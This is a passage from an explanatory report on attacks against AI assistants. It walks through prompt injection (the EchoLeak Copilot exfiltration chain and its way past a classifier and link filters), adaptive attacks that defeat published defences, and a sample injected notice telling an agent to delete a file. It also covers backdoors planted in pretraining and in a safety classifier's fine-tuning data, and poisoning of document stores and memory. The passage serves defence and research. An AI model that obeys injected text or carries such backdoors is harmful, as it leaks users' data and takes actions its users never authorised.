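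Such a model would still face a problem that a database doesn't have. A database only needs to compare a customer's name with other names, but a CV has to influence the score. The building firm's assistant has an even harder job, because the manager wants it to act on some of the requests in suppliers' emails, such as a request for another copy of an invoice. Labelling the whole email as data would not help the assistant decide which requests to grant.

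### The confused deputy

David C suggests that security teams stop thinking of prompt injection as a kind of code injection and treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts an idea from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which he tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own folder, so the operating system gave it permission to write there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging information. Tymshare kept its billing records in the compiler's folder, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

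A confused deputy is a program that acts on someone's behalf but mistakenly uses its own, greater authority. In Hardy's example, a compiler had permission to change billing records, but the customer using it did not. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, and no way to keep the two separate.

He considered making the compiler check file names, but the compiler would then have needed to know every sensitive file in advance. He preferred to use a *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply one for the debugging output. A customer without permission to write to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

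This works because the compiler's programmers know which part of its code acts for the customer and which part acts for Tymshare. By contrast, an assistant's request to send a file results from the whole prompt, including the manager's words and perhaps a stranger's, and nobody can reliably trace it to one of them. This makes the model *inherently* confusable. David C therefore tells organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to reconsider using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

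### The airline's chatbot again

In the Dell interview, Cicotte conflates the two kinds of injection when he diagnoses the airline chatbot. He attributes the database errors to malicious SQL typed into the chatbot's input fields, and he recommends parameterised queries as a defence against both kinds.

That is good advice if the application pastes whatever the customer types into a database command. (The error message alone doesn't prove an attack, because a customer called O'Brien could cause it too.) But suppose the developers follow the advice and give the model a tool that looks up a customer's miles with this query:

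`SELECT miles FROM accounts WHERE member_number = ?`

A customer then words a message so that the model requests the lookup with another customer's member number. The query is valid, and the database treats the number purely as data. It returns the other customer's balance, and no syntax error appears in the logs. The parameterised query has prevented SQL injection but not prompt injection. OWASP warns of the database half of this problem, in which attackers swap a permitted value for one they have no right to use. A better defence here is for the application to take the member number from the customer's login, so that the model never chooses it.

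Some applications also let the model write the SQL. Willison was already experimenting with this in 2022, giving GPT-3 a description of a database's tables and a question in plain English. The model's output is then the command, so the developer has no fixed command to put a placeholder in. An attacker who steers the model can change what the command does. The developer can still limit the damage by allowing the application's database account only to read a few records.

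Cicotte recommends least privilege, which would help in all of these cases. His web application firewall would help less against prompt injection, because a malicious request in plain English contains none of the SQL that the firewall detects.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office products. It searches an employee's mailbox and the company's files, then adds relevant passages to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could use Copilot to steal data by sending an employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities).

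According to Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the attacker could send the email from any address and didn't need an account at the company. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that an attacker could make this more likely by mentioning common workplace topics in the email, such as leave of absence.

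The attack then had to get past several safeguards. Microsoft's prompt injection classifier missed the email because the instructions seemed to be addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot couldn't send email, so the researchers had it put the stolen data into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but it missed links written in an alternative format. The researchers used the address as an image link, so the employee's browser would try to load it automatically.

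The browser loaded images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, so the data could reach the attacker's server through Microsoft's server. The filter in Claude Cowork had a similar gap.

Ravia compares Copilot to a privileged program that fetches protected data for an unprivileged one, another example of the confused deputy. But the rest of the attack chain relied on ordinary weaknesses in web software. Reddy and Gujral worked from public information and did not reproduce the attack. They expect that a stricter list of approved sites would have stopped the automatic leak even after Copilot had followed the email's instructions, but they don't expect that labelling outside text alone would have stopped it.

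The attack could expose anything in Copilot's prompt. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* page lists the chat history, documents and messages Copilot had retrieved, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of users and organisations. Aim gives conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack, but the Aim Labs page says companies could configure Copilot to ignore external email. With that setting, the building firm couldn't use the assistant to answer suppliers.

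According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published a notice on 11 June. It classed the flaw as critical and told customers they didn't need to act. Microsoft stated that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. GCVE (2025) reproduces the public record, which includes a CISA entry dated 14 June that also lists exploitation as "none".

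Microsoft runs the servers and was in the best position to look for attacks, but outsiders can't easily check its answer. A victim would probably have noticed little, because the attacker could use the email to tell Copilot not to mention it, and the leak would have looked like a broken image. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related detection problem with ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user connected it to Gmail. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's systems, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and the paper treats it as a demonstration, not as evidence of real victims.

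Specialists also disagreed about how serious EchoLeak was. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, while NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, scored it 7.5. Both agreed that an attacker needed no privileges and could seriously harm confidentiality. They differed over whether the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component and whether the attacker could also alter data. Microsoft filed the flaw under a general category for injection, which describes a failure to neutralise "special elements" in text. A developer can neutralise a special element such as the quotation mark in O'Brien, but the instructions in the EchoLeak email looked like ordinary business requests.

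Aim's claim that EchoLeak was the first of its kind depends on the term "zero-click". *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024, that let a hostile email make the assistant gather information from the inbox and hide it in a link. The data leaked only if the employee clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

More flaws of this kind have appeared in Copilot since EchoLeak. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) summarises SearchLeak, a flaw found by the security company Varonis that combined prompt injection with web security weaknesses to steal emails and authentication codes through crafted links. Microsoft patched it, and in August 2026 patched another prompt injection flaw that Varonis had found. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt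 Injection* (2026) describes this flaw as also allowing data theft through a crafted link. David C's argument would predict this pattern, because Microsoft can close each route for stealing data as researchers find it, but the model can still treat a stranger's text as an instruction.

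## How far filters and training reduce prompt injection

Developers can't guarantee that a language model will ignore instructions from untrusted sources, but they can make it follow such instructions less often. Researchers measure this with the *attack success rate*, commonly defined as either the share of individual attempts that achieve the attacker's goal or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt does. The second figure is usually much higher, because a scenario counts as a successful attack even if only one of 200 attempts works.

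The rate also depends on the attacker. A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker writes text to get past a known defence and revises it until it works.

### Detecting, marking and ranking

Detection usually means having a second, smaller model read each incoming email or web page before the main one does. The smaller model estimates whether the text contains an injection, and the software withholds anything it flags. Most of the detectors examined in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) were trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. This approach assumes that injections read differently from ordinary writing and that new ones resemble old ones. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier because it read like a note to a colleague.

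Some detectors test how text affects a model. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text that follows, and flags the text as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call was probably prompted by the tools' output rather than the user's request. Both methods assume that an attacker can't write text that passes the check and then manipulates the model.

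Marking leaves the outside text in the prompt but labels it for the model. Microsoft researchers proposed the best-known version, *spotlighting*, in March 2024. The developer adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text and instructs the model to respect them. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Both are easy to add and require no retraining, but they work only if the model gives the markers or the repeated request more weight than a persuasive email. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines spotlighting with a detector called Prompt Shields.

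The third defence is to train the model to give the operator's and user's instructions priority over any in a document or web page. Developers train it on many examples of outside text containing instructions, so that it learns to carry on with the original task. StruQ and Meta SecAlign are two published versions. Both depend on the model applying this training to attacks it has never seen and being able to tell where each piece of text came from. An attacker can make the source harder to tell by writing an email that looks like a message from the operator.

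### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked twelve published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks, and the rest target prompt injection.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker, all of which follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how close it came to working, and uses the best attempts to write new ones.

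- A gradient-based attacker uses the model's internal calculations to decide which tokens to change. The researchers found this unreliable and tried it only on RPO.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that writes attacks and receives further training on the results. It made five tries in each of 32 sessions per test case.
- A search attacker uses one language model to rewrite earlier attempts and another to score them from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries to the target.
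- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their text.

For most of the injection defences, the researchers used AgentDojo, a public test bed in which an agent does simulated office tasks and meets hostile text along the way. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. These are the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

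| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON (second run) | 58% | 0% | 89% |

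When the search worked, it typically needed between 13 and 46 queries. PIGuard did best, but the agent using it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent.

The trained models did no better. The fixed attack succeeded against Meta SecAlign 5% of the time, and the search succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat StruQ in every case tested, mostly by imitating messages from the system. It also beat Data Sentinel and Circuit Breakers every time, and RPO 98% of the time.

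One of the successful texts was a notice to the agent that, under a new company policy, anyone rescheduling a meeting must log the change by deleting a certain temporary file. Companies send notices like this, so a detector strict enough to catch it would flag many real notices too.

The results for a newer model, GPT-5 Mini, were less one-sided. The fixed attack never worked on it, and the search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence but only 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, which is too strong for this case. They expect a larger budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini as well, but they didn't test this.

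People were better attackers than the automated search attack. The competitors collectively broke all 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search attack broke 69%. Most individual submissions failed, but the competitors beat every challenge in the study, including Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by MELON, where the share of submissions that succeeded rounds to 0.0%. In several challenges, submissions succeeded more often with a defence than without one. This probably reflects who took part in each challenge more than the effect of the defence, because the competitors' skill varied widely.

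The researchers gave their attackers advantages that an outsider would lack, such as plenty of computing power and, when attacking detectors, the detector's confidence score after each try. They justify this as normal practice in security, where a defence shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. Their study shows that these defences can be broken but doesn't estimate how often criminals would break them. The search tests left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads outside text.

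### Rehearsing on one system to attack another

An attacker who emails the building firm can't see its assistant's reasoning, and the manager might notice 800 strange messages. But the attacker can pay for access to the same model, test messages on it privately and send the firm only the version that works.

Tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, suggest that this kind of rehearsal helps attackers. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes an experiment on an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random sample of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had not used during development. The strongest older attack worked 11% of the time, and the strongest new one worked 81% of the time.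 The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and Slack environments, which they weren't designed for.

In a larger competition run by the security company Gray Swan, attacks also carried over between models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who wrote up the results, include staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and both government institutes. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that beat the more resistant models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses therefore has a reason to practise on the most resistant one available.

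### What repeated attempts add

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects another. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each hostile email independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, ten emails give the attacker about a 10% chance of at least one success, a hundred give 63%, and five hundred give over 99%. To keep the attacker's chance over a hundred emails below 1%, a defender would need to cut the success rate per email to about 0.01%.

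Measured success rates are often well below what this formula predicts. When CAISI tried five hostile tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, success would have been almost certain. In a Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

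The gap arises because an average rate hides differences between targets. If attacks always succeed in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine, a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and making a hundred attempts on each scenario doesn't raise the share of scenarios where an attack succeeds. One test in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, comes close to this pattern. An attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen, and 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in about nine of the scenarios, but all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario.

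The formula underestimates the danger when an attacker learns from earlier attempts. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker did badly at first and then improved sharply once it found a few texts that partly worked, so a calculation based on its early attempts would have been too low. Attempts on different victims also aren't independent. One instruction hidden on a popular web page reaches every agent that reads the page, and if it fools one copy of a model, it will probably fool many others.

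### Results for the 2026 models

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives both kinds of success rate, with and without the company's additional safeguards. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of attempts that succeeded and the second is the number of scenarios with at least one success. All results are for models using extended thinking, which means they reason at length before acting.

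| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 10 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

The safeguards in the first two rows are "probes", which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test used auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking actions before they run.

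Opus 5 came out about two months after Opus 4.8, so this is a large improvement in a short time. Anthropic describes all three tests as adaptive, but the attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models before attacking Opus 5. An attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might have done better. On the other hand, the attackers in the coding and computer tests could practise on the test scenarios, which real attackers usually can't.

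The browser test's result of zero led The Decoder to run the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the 129 environments are a fair sample of what browsers encounter, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2% of environments. A larger problem than sampling error is that the next attacker may try something that none of the environments contain. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a commissioned test of auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, recorded no successful attacks, but that a researcher's targeted attack then worked about 60–80% of the time on a small sample.

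Anthropic says an attack has to defeat the probes and the classifier "independently". The two act at different points, but their failures may still be correlated. For example, text that resembles an ordinary business request could get past the probes and lead to an ordinary-looking action that also gets past the classifier. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several detectors didn't stop their adaptive attacks.

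Comparing companies is harder. Anthropic tested several developers' models with 1,130 attacks from a Gray Swan competition that had worked on many models. Within 15 attempts, the attacks succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test wasn't adaptive, because the attacks were fixed in advance, and Anthropic was comparing its own product with its competitors'.

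OpenAI has published less detail. According to VentureBeat, the card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI scored its newer GPT-6 Sol at 99.99% for resisting direct injection and 97.13% for indirect. If those scores are the share of attacks that failed, almost 3% of the indirect attacks worked.

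Gray Swan has since launched its own public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model that companies can run themselves. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts the rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%. A company's choice of model can therefore matter more than any filter in Nasr and colleagues' study. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, but it also ran the competition and supplied the attack tool for Anthropic's coding and computer tests, so much of the evidence on current models depends on one company's methods.

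Some academic work suggests that training on more varied attacks could improve results further. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH used two automated tools to collect attacks on a small model, then retrained it separately on each collection. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that the version trained on 7,132 attacks did worse than the one trained on 4,282. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked the version trained on more attacks in 47.5% of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other. The same pattern appeared in three of four setups. The researchers think the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings of a few tricks.

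The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The retrained model completed slightly more of the ordinary tasks than the original, so making a model more resistant doesn't always make it less useful.

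### Injections on public web pages

Laboratory rates don't show how often anyone attempts these attacks. In April 2026, Google reported on a search for injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The researchers first looked for familiar phrases, such as variations on "ignore your instructions". They then used Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and people checked the results. Without the later steps, most of the hits would have been articles about prompt injection.

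Much of what remained was fairly harmless. Some site owners told AI systems to change their tone as a prank, to add context to a summary or to stay away, and one lured them to a page that never finished loading. Others tried to make assistants recommend their business over competitors. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and several sites contained commands to delete the files on a user's machine, though Google thought these commands were unlikely to work. Most of these injections looked like experiments or pranks by individuals. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

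Detections in the malicious category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's post doesn't include a total for the category, so the increase could be only a few pages.

The study probably missed the most skilful attacks. A search that starts from familiar phrases would not find a text like the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI. The archive also excludes most social media and all private email. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because attackers can now do more with a hijacked agent and can automate their work.

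### What a lower rate is worth

These defences can be useful without stopping every attacker. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed once. At the rates in the coding results, that would be about 14 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 180 against Opus 5. Each additional attempt takes time and gives the defender another chance to notice. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, and most of what Google found came from such attackers.

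Lower rates also leave fewer harmful requests for other controls to catch. Suppose the building firm receives 100 hostile emails a year. If 30% of them fool the assistant, the firm's permission checks have to stop 30 harmful requests. If the checks miss one in twenty, the firm suffers an average of 1.5 incidents a year. If only 0.5% of the emails fool the assistant, the same checks would let through about one harmful request every 40 years. This calculation assumes that the emails that fool the assistant are no better than the others at getting past the checks, which is reasonable for mass-produced attacks. It would be a poor guide to an attack by a competitor who studied the firm and wrote a request that its rules allow.

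Detectors can also do harm. PromptGuard, for example, discards the whole of any email or document it flags, including information the agent needs. In the Waterloo researchers' tests, it blocked slightly more of one kind of attack than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected finished only 16% of its users' tasks during those attacks. Someone could therefore disrupt the building firm by adding a suspicious line to a shared document, even if the assistant never obeyed it.

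## Manipulated data in training, retrieval and memory

Defences against prompt injection mostly look for instructions in the text a model reads. An attacker who can change the facts a model relies on may not need to give it instructions. This is the "data manipulation" in Dell's reply, a term that covers several attacks.

Data poisoning targets a model's training, which usually has two main stages. In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of examples that demonstrate particular behaviour. False data can also reach a finished model through the documents it searches, the notes it keeps between sessions and the results its tools return.

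| Where the false data enters | Access the attacker needs | How long the effect lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Control of web pages that the developer will collect | As long as the model is in use, unless later training removes it | Find the documents and retrain, or continue training on clean data |
| Fine-tuning | Write access to a smaller, often private, set of examples | As long as the fine-tuned version is in use | Return to the earlier model and fine-tune it on clean examples |
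| Document store | A way to add or edit a document | Until someone removes the document | Delete the document or restore the old version |
| Long-term memory | A way to get one document or web page in front of the assistant | Until someone deletes the memory | Delete the memory and any others based on it |
| A task in progress | A way to write an email, comment or review that the agent will read | One task | Reverse the agent's actions, where possible |

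Removing the false data doesn't undo what the system has already done. If the building firm's assistant gives the manager a false account number and she pays a thief, correcting the file won't recover the money.

### Getting text into a pretraining set

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues investigated whether an outsider could plant text in the web-scale datasets that developers use. They described two methods that need little technical skill.

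Split-view poisoning exploits datasets that are lists of web addresses, whose contents each developer downloads later. Some of the domains on a list will have expired, and anyone who buys one can change what the developer downloads. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, says that about $1,000 is often enough to buy the domains needed to poison a dataset. For one dataset of images and captions, the price was as low as $60.

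In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker adds false text to a web page just before the page is copied for a dataset. Wikipedia, for example, publishes a snapshot of its pages twice a month, at known times. False text added just before a snapshot goes into the download even if a volunteer removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in this way, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models.

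They left open how much poisoned text an attacker would need. Later experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so on this assumption an attacker needs more poisoned documents to attack a larger model.

### The 250-document study

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input. Ordinary tests can easily miss it because the model behaves normally without the trigger. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* gives the example of a backdoor that makes a model leak sensitive data.

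*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported what was then the largest pretraining experiment on backdoors. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text.

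Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining.

The researchers tested each model on 300 ordinary prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the output's *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable text is. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

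The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. Their share of the largest model's training text is therefore:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

13 billion × 20 = 260 billion training tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, or one token in 620,000, and 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's. The attack worked about equally well on both, although the larger model saw more than 20 times as much clean text. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the text, as earlier work assumed, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of this length.

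In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 such documents would make up about one token in 24 million. The study's largest training set was a fraction of that size, so it is unknown whether 250 would still be enough.

### What the study leaves open

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger dataset gives attackers more places to plant text while the number of documents they need stays about the same. The inference is reasonable for simple backdoors, but it doesn't account for the filtering developers do before training. Documents that end in hundreds of random tokens are probably among the easier ones to filter out.

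Gibberish is also only a nuisance, and Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The researchers tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. These experiments don't show whether a more complicated behaviour, such as an agent leaking files only in certain circumstances, would need more examples.

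The only harmful behaviour in the study came from fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. With Llama, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. But an attacker would have to be able to edit the fine-tuning data, which is harder than publishing a web page.

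Most importantly, Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the safety training that developers do before release, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Earlier evidence on survival is inconclusive. One study found that gibberish backdoors did survive, but its largest models had only 7 billion parameters and less training text than is usual for their size. Another found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but those backdoors weren't inserted during pretraining.

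Training on more clean data may help remove a backdoor. When the researchers continued training the Pythia models without any poisoned text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The rate differed between the three versions they compared, and they couldn't explain why. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would have no direct way to check that the backdoor was gone.

The joint guidance recommends adding clean data during training to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. The 250-document study, which came out five months later, gives a reason to doubt this advice, because twenty times as much clean text did not protect the larger models when the poisoned documents were spread throughout training.

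### An insider and a classifier

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, and companies usually control who can edit them. The likely attacker is therefore an employee, a contractor or someone who has taken over one of their accounts.

Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied an attack of this kind in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, as part of an Anthropic fellowship. A constitutional classifier is a model that screens requests to another model and flags harmful ones, using categories from a written set of rules. The imagined insider wants the classifier to let through any harmful request that contains a secret phrase, but still pass the company's tests.

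The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an open model, to recognise requests for help with biological weapons and similar harms. They used training sets of about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples. To poison a set, they added harmful requests that began with a fake administrator's password and labelled them harmless. About 32 such examples were enough to make the backdoor work nearly every time in all three sizes of set.

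The poisoned classifiers often got worse at catching other attacks, especially ones that also claimed special permission. This might have given the insider away. The researchers then found two ways to hide the damage, though neither was reliable:

- They added correctly labelled requests with slightly wrong passwords, so that the classifier learned to respond only to the exact phrase. This took far more poisoned examples (256, plus 256 with wrong passwords).
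- They put ordinary prompt injections into 1% of the training examples, with correct labels. A real training set might well contain these already, and the attack still needed only about 32 poisoned examples.

The researchers repeated the test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and data for one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, again adding wrong-password examples. With 32 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on 67 of 100 new requests. With 128, it worked on all 100, and neither classifier became much worse at catching the other attacks in the test. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact numbers could easily change if the test were repeated. The researchers also looked for damage using fixed sets of attacks, and human testers who revised their attacks might have noticed something wrong.

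Spot checks are a weak defence against so few poisoned examples. If 32 examples in a set of 33,000 are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 500 at random has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 3,000. Software that searched the whole set would have a better chance, especially if the same strange password appeared in every poisoned example. Bowers and colleagues didn't test this. They recommend that companies restrict who can edit the data.

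Tampering with fine-tuning data is easier to recover from than tampering with pretraining data. A company that discovers the tampering can correct the labels and fine-tune the original model again, if it has kept that model and a trustworthy copy of the data.

### Documents and memories

When an assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, as Copilot does, someone who can add to its store of documents could manipulate its answers without changing the model. At the building firm, a supplier with access to a shared folder could upload a page headed "Current payment details" that gives a false account number. The next time the manager asks which account to pay, the assistant may find that page and repeat the number.

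For an attack to work, the software has to retrieve the planted text, and the text has to cause the model to give the attacker's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports that five texts written for a particular question succeeded 90% of the time in a database of millions. At five texts per question, an attacker would need 10,000 texts to cover 2,000 questions. *UniC-RAG* (2025) covered about 2,000 questions with 100 texts by grouping similar questions and writing texts that worked for a whole group. Its success rate was over 90%.

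Texts written to rank highly for one question often repeat its wording more than ordinary documents do. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes using such differences to filter out suspicious passages before they reach the model. An attacker who knows about the filter can write more naturally, though the text may then rank lower. The page about payment details wouldn't need any tricks, because it looks like the answer to the manager's question.

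Long-term memory gives false data another way to persist. Some assistants save facts about their users, such as preferences and current projects, and add the relevant ones to later prompts. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, describes the process as a series of sessions:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the user's request in session *t*, Mₜ₋₁ is the memory left after the previous session, ρ is the retrieval method, and cₜ is what it retrieves. If the assistant saves the attacker's text in one session, later sessions can retrieve it without the attacker doing anything more.

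*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested a delayed version of this attack, in which a document, web page or code repository leads an assistant to save a made-up fact about its user. For example, a supplier's attachment might lead the firm's assistant to record that the manager accepts changes of bank details by email. The assistant could act on this false preference weeks later, when everyone has forgotten the attachment.

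The attack got GPT-5.5 to save false memories up to 99.8% of the time and Kimi K2.6 up to 95%. When an assistant later retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of tests, depending on the model. That range excludes conversations in which the assistant never retrieved the memory, so the attack's overall success rate is lower.

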